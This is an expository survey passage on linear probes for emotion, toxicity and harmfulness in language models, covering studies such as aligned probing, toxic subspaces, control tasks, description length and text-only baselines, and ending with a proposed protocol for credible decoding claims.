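Despite its playful title, *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* measures only how well classifiers label texts. The work on emotion vectors goes further by showing that a model's representation of desperation can change what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues call this a "functional emotion", meaning a pattern of behaviour modelled on that of a person feeling an emotion and driven by an internal representation of the emotion concept. They say that functional emotions don't imply any subjective experience.

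Several of their findings fit the view that the vectors represent emotions in general rather than a state of the model itself. The same vector is active whether the desperate person is the user, a character in a story or the assistant. The researchers found separate representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's, but these worked the same way when two generic characters replaced the human and the assistant. The replication in base Gemma also fits this view, since that model has no assistant character whose emotions these could be. A representation of fear makes it easier to predict what a frightened character will say next, and a model can learn one from human writing without being afraid.

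The vectors also tend to reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues caution against making too much of this difference. A transformer can use attention to retrieve earlier emotional context when needed, so it might track a lasting state without keeping it constantly active, and their probes could have missed such a state.

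## Probes for toxicity across a model's layers

Toxicity is harder to locate than sentiment because the label covers several kinds of language and because a model can write toxic text as well as read it. Waldis and colleagues accounted for both complications in a study of 22 models, mostly from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. These include six training checkpoints of one model and three versions trained to be less toxic. They call their method "aligned probing" because it compares what probes can decode with what the same models write.

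### Four ways to pair activations with scores

The researchers took about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen so that their toxicity scores did not differ significantly from those of the full dataset. Each model generated 25 continuations of every prompt, and Perspective API scored the prompts and the continuations. The researchers then fitted linear probes at each layer to predict the prompt scores and the continuation scores, using the average activations of the prompt and of the continuation separately.

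| Pairing | Activations from | Score to predict | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | the prompt | the prompt's toxicity | 0.83 |
| Forward | the continuation | the prompt's toxicity | 0.73 |
| Output | the continuation | the continuation's toxicity | 0.72 |
| Backward | the prompt | the highest toxicity among the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

The correlations are between predicted and actual scores at the best layer, averaged over six kinds of toxicity and six pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 0.83 means the probe accounts for roughly 69% of the variation in the scores, and 0.67 means about 45%.

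The Forward result shows that a continuation's activations carry information about the prompt. The correlation took six layers to pass 0.60, which fits the idea that attention gradually moves this information from the prompt's tokens to the continuation's.

The Backward result does not establish that the model has already settled on a toxic continuation while reading the prompt, because a probe that detected only the prompt's toxicity would also predict the continuation's fairly well. Toxic prompts tend to lead to more toxic continuations. The most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.61 on average after a toxic prompt and 0.25 after a harmless one. Testing whether the probe detects anything more than the prompt's toxicity would require equally toxic prompts whose continuations differ in toxicity.

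Decoding was best in the first third of the layers and declined through the rest. The results also became less stable, with a standard deviation across data splits and random seeds of 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23. The early peak resembles that of the emotion probes in Llama, which also pooled all the tokens and probably relied on individual words. Later layers may add so much else to the residual stream that a linear probe has more trouble extracting the information, so the decline doesn't show that they discard it.

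### Six kinds of toxicity

Perspective gives separate scores for several kinds of toxicity, and Waldis and colleagues measured how much each kind depends on single words. They scored each word of a prompt by itself, took the highest score, and subtracted the score of the whole prompt. A positive result means one word is enough to explain the prompt's score. A result near or below zero means the toxicity depends more on context, as in "If you want to kill".

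| Kind | Average prompt score | Depends mainly on | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | 0.19 | single words | 0.67 |
| Profanity | 0.12 | single words | 0.63 |
| Insult | 0.10 | context | 0.57 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.08 | single words | 0.67 |
| Identity attack | 0.06 | context | 0.55 |
| Threat | 0.04 | context | 0.54 |

The last column gives the highest score among 25 continuations, averaged over toxic prompts.

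Probes decoded kinds of toxicity signalled by particular words better, and in earlier layers, than threats and other kinds that depend on context. Decoding peaked in the lowest layers for sexually explicit language and around layer 7 for identity attacks. A swear word is recognisable from its own token, but the name of a religious group appears in both attacks and harmless remarks, so the model has to combine it with the surrounding words before a probe can detect an attack.

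The narrow range of threat scores may explain part of the gap. The scores average only 0.04, so most prompts hardly differ in how threatening they are. A narrow range tends to lower a correlation even when the probe's typical error is small.

### Why better decoding goes with both more and less toxic output

Two results from this study seem to contradict each other. Of the six kinds of toxicity, the models produce more of the kinds that probes decode better, with a correlation of up to 0.81. But models whose activations carry more information about the prompt's toxicity write less toxic text, with a correlation of −0.89 in the Forward pairing on toxic prompts.

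Both can be true because one comparison varies the kind of toxicity and the other varies the model. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

| | Decoding of the prompt's toxicity | Toxicity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, profanity | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Model A, threats | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Model B, profanity | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Model B, threats | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Within each model, profanity is easier to decode than threats and more common in the output. But Model B generates less profanity and fewer threats, even though both are easier to decode from its activations.

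The correlation across kinds of toxicity probably has a common cause. A swear word is easy for a probe to detect, easy for a model to repeat and easy for Perspective to score, so profanity ranks high on both measures. Making profanity harder to decode wouldn't necessarily make a model swear less.

The correlation across models mostly reflects instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The comparison covers six pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. On toxic prompts, the pretrained models' worst continuations score between 0.58 and 0.63, and the tuned models' between 0.21 and 0.42. Tuning also makes the prompt's toxicity easier to decode, especially for threats and insults. Because the two groups are so distinct, a strong correlation shows little more than that tuning changes both the continuation scores and how easily the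 prompt's toxicity can be decoded.

Waldis and colleagues suggest that models are less toxic when they "know more" about the toxicity of the input. But the way a model responds could also make the input's toxicity easier to detect. Tuned models often answer with phrases like "as a helpful assistant". If they do so mainly after toxic prompts, a probe can use the continuation's activations to tell that the prompt was toxic. The researchers found that the tuned models remained less toxic when continuations with such phrases were excluded, but this check measured the toxicity of the output, not the accuracy of the probes.

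### What happens when the model skips a layer

To test for a causal link, the researchers ran the pretrained OLMo model while skipping one layer at a time, from layers 2 to 10, where decoding is strong. If information about the prompt's toxicity helps the model avoid toxic text, removing it should make the output more toxic. On average, the toxicity of the worst continuation rose by 2.0 points, presumably out of 100. Skipping layer 7 produced the largest rise, 6.2 points. Profanity rose by up to 16 points and threats only slightly.

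The direction of the effect fits the hypothesis, but skipping a layer removes whatever it contributes to grammar, topic and the link between distant words, as well as its information about toxicity. A damaged model might copy more words from the prompt, which would increase profanity in particular. Skipping layer 7 also leaves in place everything the earlier layers added to the residual stream, including their information about toxicity.

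A more specific test would remove only the toxicity direction and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction. Skipping later layers as well, where decoding is weaker, would have shown whether the rise is specific to layers that encode toxicity well. The experiment covered only one model and no layers after the tenth, so it is weak evidence for a causal role.

### Changes during training and at lower precision

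In OLMo, toxicity becomes decodable early in training, and the model's toxic behaviour also develops early. After 100,000 training steps, less than a fifth of the total, the probes' correlations were already close to their final values. Further training mainly made them more consistent across repeated runs. The toxicity of the worst continuations of toxic prompts, averaged over the six kinds, was 0.50 after 5,000 steps, 0.57 after 100,000 and 0.58 at the end. Because decodability and toxic behaviour develop together, comparing checkpoints can't establish whether one causes the other.

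Storing OLMo's weights at 4 bits each, instead of at full precision, changed its toxicity scores by at most 0.01 for any kind of toxicity and barely changed the probing results. Researchers can therefore study compressed models on cheaper hardware.

The wording of the instruction affected the models' output more than the probes' results. When the researchers asked tuned models to complete the same texts with differently worded instructions, the toxicity of the output varied by up to 0.09, while the correlation between the probes' predictions and the prompt's toxicity varied by about 0.001.

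### One direction or several?

A linear probe with one output finds only one direction, even if toxicity has several. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, looked for several in BERT. They used a toxicity classifier to find the words that made a sentence toxic and masked them, so "you're a complete idiot" became "you're a complete" followed by a blank. They then subtracted the masked sentence's vector from the original's, which gave one difference vector per sentence. They applied principal component analysis to these differences and kept seven of the resulting directions, which span what they call a toxic subspace.

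On Wikipedia comments, one direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation along the first eight components. Removing it alone reduced the number of sentences that a linear classifier labelled toxic from 1,001 to 217 out of 2,000. Removing all seven directions brought the classifier close to chance. Removing a subspace found in one dataset also lowered accuracy on two others, to between 50% and 57%.

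These results don't show that all the information about toxicity was in the subspace, because Wang and colleagues reused the classifier they had trained before removing it. On Civil Comments, the classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to exactly 50% because it labelled every sentence non-toxic. Removing a large component can move all the sentences to one side of the old classifier's threshold and still leave differences that a new classifier could use.

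Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, tested the idea of a single toxicity direction by trying to remove different kinds of toxicity from a model's output. They trained one probe to separate toxic from non-toxic Wikipedia comments using the last layer of GPT-2 Large, and one each for insults, identity hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic comments. They subtracted either the single direction or the best-matching category direction from the activations while the model wrote. The table gives the reduction in toxicity compared with the unmodified model, grouped by the main kind of toxicity in the prompt.

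| Kind of prompt | Training comments in this category | Single direction | Category directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 8,449 | 48% | 53% |
| Insult | 7,877 | 47% | 71% |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | 32% | 70% |
| Threat | 478 | 41% | 72% |

The single direction reduced toxicity by 32% for identity hate and 41% for threats. Cho and colleagues conclude that it failed for these two categories because the training data contained few examples of them. "Failed" is too strong for reductions of this size, and rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the category directions helped almost as much for insults, which are common in the training data, as for threats.

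The geometry of the directions is a clearer reason to distinguish some of the categories. The directions for insults and obscenity were largely the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.76, while those for obscenity and threats had a similarity of only 0.18. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the insult and obscenity directions were also closest to the same list of swear words, while the threat direction was closest to words like "murdering".

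But much of what the model writes is apparently toxic in ways that the four named categories miss. When the researchers left out the direction for "other" toxic comments, average toxicity was 0.27, worse than the 0.22 they got with the single direction. Adding it back reduced toxicity to 0.14.

### Fifty-five kinds of harmfulness

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided a related concept, harmfulness, much more finely. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 55 kinds of harmful request, from racial hate to employment scams. A harmful request isn't always toxic, since someone can ask politely for help with a scam, but the results show how hard it is to count directions.

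The 55 directions were nearly the same. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. But when the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe was also highly accurate. Its accuracy means that harmfulness can't be one-dimensional, although the similarity of the directions suggests that it nearly is.

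The way the probes were trained may explain both results. For each kind of harm, the researchers used ten harmful prompts from one dataset and ten safe prompts from another, Alpaca. Every probe could therefore rely on general differences between the two datasets. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a shared part c and a part d specific to one kind of harm. If c has length 10, each d has length 2, and all of these parts are at right angles, the shared part accounts for 100/(100 + 4), or about 96%, of the squared length. The probes for all fifty-five kinds of harm would then point in almost the same direction, even if c reflected only how the two datasets were written.

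The success of the second set of probes is also less surprising with so few prompts, because thousands of activations offer many ways to distinguish ten texts from ten others. Other evidence suggests that the probes relied on quirks of their training texts. Their accuracy averaged 90% on held-out examples but only 65% on unfamiliar datasets. The words that most activated the probe for racial and ethnic hate included "quantify", "wants" and "within".

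A better way to count directions would be to train a probe on one kind of toxicity and test it on another, with harmless texts matched in topic and style. If threats and insults shared a direction, a probe trained only on insults would also separate threats from harmless remarks about violence.

### Does the direction change from layer to layer?

Even if toxicity had a single direction at each layer, that direction might differ between layers. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, fitted logistic regressions to the last token's activations at several layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Neighbouring layers had moderately similar directions, but most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The similarity was higher among late layers. They conclude that the model's representation of toxicity rotates across layers.

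A low similarity between two probes is not enough to show this, because directions can also differ with the fitting method. In the example with two neurons, the difference of means was (2, 0) and a suitable logistic direction for the same activations was (2, 1), which is 27° away. With thousands of activations the angle can be much larger. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports an average angle of 73°, or a cosine similarity of about 0.29, between directions that two fitting methods found for harmful requests in the same activations, across 12 models. Atil and colleagues used the same method at every layer, but the correlations between activations differ from layer to layer and affect a logistic probe's weights even if the toxicity signal stays the same. A more direct test would be to apply one layer's probe to another layer's activations,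 refitting only the threshold.

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, that all layers share a set of toxic directions. They recorded the output of each feed-forward block in GPT-2 Medium and a small Qwen3 model for pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, and extracted the main direction of the differences. These directions were almost identical between some neighbouring layers and quite different between others. This is close to the pattern in Llama, but Duan and colleagues interpret the differences between layers as several shared directions that are prominent at different depths.

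The researchers' test can't show whether a direction carries over between layers. They added 100 times a middle layer's toxic direction d to another layer's average activation x, then multiplied the result by the matrix E that converts the final activations into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words changed from harmless to obscene. But E(x + 100d) equals Ex + 100Ed, and the researchers already knew that Ed gives high scores to obscene words. Adding enough of d would produce this result at any layer, whether or not that layer represents toxicity along d.

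### Why toxicity can seem to be in early or late layers

The early peak in aligned probing seems to conflict with a 2024 study by Andrew Lee and others. According to Atil and colleagues, Lee's team trained a toxicity probe on the average activations of the last layer and looked for feed-forward neurons whose output vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. They found that the later feed-forward blocks were largely responsible for toxic text.

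Aligned probing shows where a linear classifier can best recognise toxicity in a text, whereas Lee and others looked for the components that push the model towards writing toxic words. Toxicity can be easiest to detect in early layers and still influence the output most in late ones, because the model has to process an insult before it can respond to it and has to choose its next word by the last layer.

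The choice of method can also determine where toxicity appears to be located. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) describes a toxic subspace built from the final layer's activations at toxic words that the model had written. This procedure can't locate toxicity in early layers because it uses only the final one. Cho and colleagues did compare layers. Subtracting their category directions reduced GPT-2's average toxicity from 0.42 to 0.36 when done at the first layer, 0.31 at the 12th, 0.16 at the 24th and 0.09 at the last. But the directions came from probes on the last layer, so they fit that layer best.

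Translating directions into words locates toxicity in yet another set of layers. When Duan and colleagues multiplied each layer's toxic direction by the output matrix E, several middle layers of Qwen3 gave swear words, while the first and last layers gave unrelated words such as "selected" and "Broadcasting". This method favours layers whose directions line up with those the model uses to choose words, so a direction in an early layer could separate toxic from harmless texts perfectly and still translate into unrelated words.

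In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B using pairs of toxic sentences and polite rewrites. Their probes could decode toxicity from early layers. In Gemma, much of the probes' score depended on first-layer features, which the researchers found with a transcoder, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder that imitates the feed-forward blocks. One of these features responded to insults about people's intelligence and another to strong swear words and slurs. Probes would be expected to detect rude words, since the rewrites replace them but keep the topic.

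The average projection of toxic texts onto the probe's direction rose most steeply at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma and layer 14 of 16 in Llama. Palit and colleagues call this the "belief point". They argue that a probe's accuracy alone can't show where a model builds a representation, because the residual stream retains what earlier layers have added. A probe may be accurate at a layer that only passes information on, whereas a steep rise suggests that the layer is adding to it.

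The size of a projection depends partly on the size of the activations, which tends to grow with depth. If toxic texts project to 10 and harmless ones to 4 at one layer, and every activation doubles at the next, the projections become 20 and 8. The projection for toxic texts has risen by 10, but the texts are no easier to tell apart. Dividing each projection by the typical size of the activations at that layer would show how much of the rise in later layers remains after accounting for this growth.

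Palit and colleagues also tested whether the same features produce the probe's score and determine the next word. At layer 22, deleting the features that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the model's most likely next word. Deleting the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time but lowered the toxicity score by less than one point. Some of this separation follows from how they selected the features. When they deleted the features that contributed to both, the toxicity score fell by 66 points and the next word changed in 38% of cases, so the model's processing of toxic text and its choice of words partly overlap.

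## Control experiments on what the probe itself contributes

A toxicity probe can score well on held-out texts for several reasons even if the model has learned nothing about toxicity, and each reason needs its own control. A powerful probe may have memorised which words go with which label. The words alone may predict the label, so that a classifier without the model would do as well. Even a network with random weights may combine the words in a way that makes the label easy to decode. The probe's direction may also depend on the prompts the researcher chose.

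### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for memorisation by probes. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

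Suppose a small probe scores 0.95 on the real task and 0.60 on the control task, while a large one scores 0.97 and 0.92. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 0.35 for the small probe and 0.05 for the large one. The large probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so memorization could explain its higher accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast.

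| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

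A probe can have low selectivity without having solved the real task by memorising. Pimentel and colleagues object that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, whereas real language requires more. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random tags and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. Activations help to identify words, so they help with any task that assigns labels word by word.

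### Random labels for whole texts

Sentiment and toxicity labels apply to whole texts, and few texts occur twice. If each text gets a random label, the training labels don't help a probe predict the held-out ones, so a probe of any size scores at chance on average. In a test with ten emotions, *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports 10.6% accuracy with shuffled training labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

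Waldis and colleagues retrained their toxicity probes on shuffled scores and took the large drop in performance as evidence that the probes can't learn random signals. But even a far more powerful probe would show the same drop on held-out prompts. Shuffling is still useful for measuring how much a probe's measured performance gains from picking the best of many layers.

Accuracy on the training texts measures a probe's capacity to memorise, which is large even for linear probes. A theorem by Thomas Cover implies that a linear probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with no penalty on its weights, can almost certainly fit random two-class labels for all 6,920 SST-2 training sentences, as long as the activation vectors have no special alignment. This is because the number of sentences is well below twice the number of activations in the layer.

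Random labels make a better control when they are attached to something that texts share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict whether a state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will correct a direct answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other connection between states and labels. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the second control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

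For news comments, the shared property could be the article they appear under. Shuffling the toxicity labels among comments on the same article would let the control probe learn only which articles attract toxic comments. Any improvement in the real probe's performance over the control probe's would then come from differences between comments on the same article.

### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to become accurate. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. One way to do this is online coding:

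1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed, and divide the texts into blocks. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling until they reach 100%.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe. With K classes this costs log₂K bits per label, or 1 bit if the classes are toxic and non-toxic.
3. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
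4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits, so good predictions make the message shorter.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label, then add up the bits.

If t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations).

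The following invented example compares two layers on 800 texts, half of them toxic.

| Labels sent | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100, without a probe | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 50 bits | 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 60 bits | 120 bits |
| 401–800 | 80 bits | 80 bits |
| Total | 290 bits | 390 bits |

In the last block, encoding the labels takes 0.2 bits per label with either layer, so an ordinary comparison of probes trained on 400 texts would show no difference between the layers. But the probe on layer B needed more examples to reach that figure, which suggests that the label is harder to extract from layer B.

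In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length was more reliable than accuracy. On ELMo's embedding layer, a large probe predicted random tags more accurately (96.3%) than real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. Across ten probe designs, comparing accuracies gave the wrong result for this layer in eight, and comparing description lengths gave it in none. The ranking of ELMo's upper two layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, but their ranking by description length did not. A second way of computing description length, which explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, led to the same conclusions.

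Online coding needs no random task, so it works for labels on whole texts. Waldis and colleagues used it as a check and again found that toxicity is easiest to decode in early layers. But a short description shows only that some feature that predicts the label is easy to learn. If most toxic texts in a dataset contain a swear word, a probe that detects swearing will also produce a short description.

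### Baselines that use only the words

The most direct control for vocabulary is a classifier trained on the text alone, without the model's activations. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which measure how often each word occurs in a text and give less weight to words that occur in most texts. *From Encoding to Generation* compares this classifier with several other baselines on the same ten emotions.

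| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest class average, selected layer | 52.1% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe beat guessing by about 54 points, but TF-IDF accounts for 45 of them, so the remaining nine are the better estimate of what the model adds. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which probes moral judgements, requires a ten-point lead over TF-IDF in one of its tests. The emotion probe would narrowly miss that threshold. Any fixed margin is arbitrary, so reporting the lead with a confidence interval is more informative.

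Toxicity can be detected fairly well from words alone. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 for TF-IDF trained on about 5,000 labelled texts, and 0.84 with 500. A probe that scored 0.90 on the same data would therefore not show that the model adds anything. For sentiment, TF-IDF reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe transferred from another model without new labels. The paper attributes this gap to sarcasm and phrases like "not bad". The gap also depends on the texts, since on Yelp reviews a classifier using short word sequences slightly outperformed the 2017 network with the sentiment unit.

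A single weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies unsafe prompts, trains baseline classifiers on single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and text length, using the same data splits as for the probe. It then compares the probe with the best of these classifiers, which uses the character sequences.

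TF-IDF doesn't capture the similarity between "dreadful" and "awful" if only one of them appeared in the training texts. Static word embeddings do, because they give words with similar uses similar vectors, whatever the sentence. Comparing a probe on these embeddings with one on a later layer therefore separates the contribution of word meanings from that of context. The model's first layer is an even harder baseline to beat, because it has already combined some information between words. For emotion in Llama 3.1 8B, no later layer did better than the first.

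### The same network with random weights

An untrained network's activations also carry information about its input, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares sentiment probes on BERT with probes on randomly reinitialised copies of it. For each layer, the researchers averaged the vectors of each IMDB review and trained a linear probe on the averages. They argue that the quantity of interest is how much better the probes perform on the trained network than on the random ones.

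A linear probe can classify sentiment well even from the activations of a random network. If every word has a fixed random vector, the average of those vectors is a compressed version of the text's word counts. With hundreds of dimensions, much of that information survives, so the probe can still learn that "superb" is positive.

A researcher can either randomise all of a model's weights or keep the trained word embeddings and randomise only the layers above them. The second version tests what those layers learned in training. When Voita and Titov did this with ELMo, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. It was 462,000 bits with the embeddings alone, so even random layers made the labels easier to extract by mixing in some context. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also randomises the layers of a small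 model, Pythia 160M, while keeping its embeddings, and probes them for the latitude and longitude of places. At the last layer, the probes still explained about 38% of the variation in the coordinates.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide what a layer contributes. Suppose a classifier that uses only words labels 90% of sentences correctly, and a layer outputs the correct sentiment for the 10% that the classifier gets wrong and zero for all others. A probe on that layer would perform at chance on 90% of sentences, so its accuracy would be only 55%. Subtraction would give the layer a score of -35 points, although a probe that used both the words and the layer could label every sentence correctly.

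Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the baseline to both probes. With B for the baseline's vector, h for the layer's activations and [ ; ] for joining two vectors, the layer's contribution is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's performance and the zeros fill the place of the missing activations. If Perf is the negative of the loss in bits, the result estimates the usable information that the layer adds to the baseline.

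For sentiment, conditional probing gave almost the same results as simple subtraction. On SST-2, with ELMo's word embeddings as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.18 and 0.13 bits for the next two layers, and conditional probing gave 0.17 and 0.13. In theory the conditional figure can't be lower, because the probe can ignore the baseline, so the difference of 0.01 is probably estimation error. The agreement suggests that these layers keep nearly all the sentiment information in the embeddings and add a little more.

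In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers, but conditional probing showed that only what was already available from the embeddings faded. The same could be true of toxicity, which Waldis and colleagues found harder to decode after the first third of the layers. Later layers may lose information about individual swear words while keeping information derived from context. Conditional probing with word embeddings as the baseline would test this.

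### Predicting activations from known features

The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues, which predicts activations from known properties of the text, can also control for words. It is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, scored by its unexplained variance, the squared prediction error divided by the total variation in the activations. The rise in unexplained variance after dropping a group of features measures what that group contributes beyond the remaining features.

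In BERT, leaving out grammatical features made the prediction worse even when static word embeddings remained, so the grammar that probes decode isn't merely a by-product of word identity. Leaving out the word embeddings worsened the prediction more. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds in the top layers, but those sounds accounted for almost none of the variation in those layers.

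A toxicity study could predict activations from word embeddings, topic, length and human toxicity ratings, then measure how much worse the predictions get without the ratings. Shen and colleagues warn that a group's measured contribution depends on how many features it contains. A single rating can explain variation along only one direction, so it would look minor beside hundreds of word features even if the model relied heavily on toxicity. The massive activations that disrupt sparse autoencoders could also dominate the total variance, so the researcher would need to remove or rescale them.

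### Whether the same direction comes back

Researchers often treat a probe's direction as the model's direction for a concept, which makes sense only if different reasonable procedures lead to similar directions. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating a probing study with other random seeds and data splits. A logistic probe with a weight penalty has only one best solution, so the seed hardly matters once the fit has converged, but a different sample of texts can still change the direction.

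The type of probe matters more. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), whose concepts include the sentiment of Yelp reviews, studies a family of directions that can be written, up to scale, as

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along the difference of means. When λ is small, w gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, which usually separates the classes better. If there are fewer texts than activations and the classes are separable, a logistic probe with almost no penalty tends towards yet another direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Two probes can therefore point in quite different directions and still rank texts alike. Comparing their scores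 on new texts is a better test of whether they detect the same thing.

Directions built from prompts also depend on the prompts' wording, which is a weakness. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for evaluation awareness, a model's apparent recognition that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Each pair's direction was the difference between the average activations under its two presentations. Across ten models, two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

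The choice of wording also changed the conclusions. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the pair of wordings, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison of models would need about nine pairs, even on generous assumptions, and that adding more test items would barely help.

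Noël also measured how well a direction without content can score. Given n pairs of activation vectors aᵢ and bᵢ, the control is

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where each sᵢ is randomly 1 or −1, so that the direction no longer points consistently from one condition to the other. Noël scored these directions as the original study had, by taking the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction. They reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The test set made high scores easy, since word counts alone separated its classes with an AUROC of 0.993. They did equally well on a dataset of harmful and harmless instructions, where even text length reached 0.80.

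Sentiment may be more stable than evaluation awareness. The emotion directions that Reichman and colleagues found in synthetic sentences were close to those in human writing. But sentiment and evaluation-awareness directions are built the same way, and the evidence for an arousal axis in small models depended on which model wrote the stories. Noël's control, which chooses the sign of each pair at random, would also suit toxicity directions built from insults and their polite rewrites.

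### A protocol for a credible decoding claim

1. Choose the layer, pooling method and penalty on validation texts, and use the test texts only once. Report the scores for all layers.
2. Train several text-only classifiers on the same split, and report the probe's lead over the best one with a confidence interval.
3. Train the same probe on static word embeddings, on the model's first layer and on several copies of the network with random weights.
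4. Add the layer's activations to the strongest baseline and measure the improvement.
5. Report the description length, or at least the accuracy at several training-set sizes, especially when comparing layers.
6. Shuffle the labels within groups of texts that share a source or topic. For a direction built from pairs, randomise the signs. Repeat the choice of layer for each control.
7. Rebuild the direction with other samples, fitting methods and, where it comes from prompts, about ten wordings. Report every score as well as the average.
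8. Limit the claim to what these controls support, which is that the layer makes the label easier to predict than the words do. They don't rule out nuisance attributes or show that the model uses the information.

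## Experiments with matched and edited texts

A probe can beat every word-based baseline and still measure something that only correlates with toxicity or sentiment. To test for this, researchers vary one property of a text and check whether the probe's score changes. They either write matched versions from scratch or edit existing texts, for instance by rewriting a restaurant review's comments on the food but not those on the service.

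### Two scores with the same AUROC

The need for such tests is clearest from two scores that Klein compares, T and T + 0.5N, where T is 1 for toxic comments and N is 1 for comments that mention a religious group. The table gives both scores for all four kinds of comment.

| Comment | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mentions a religious group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Toxic, doesn't mention one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
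| Harmless, mentions a religious group | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, doesn't mention one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

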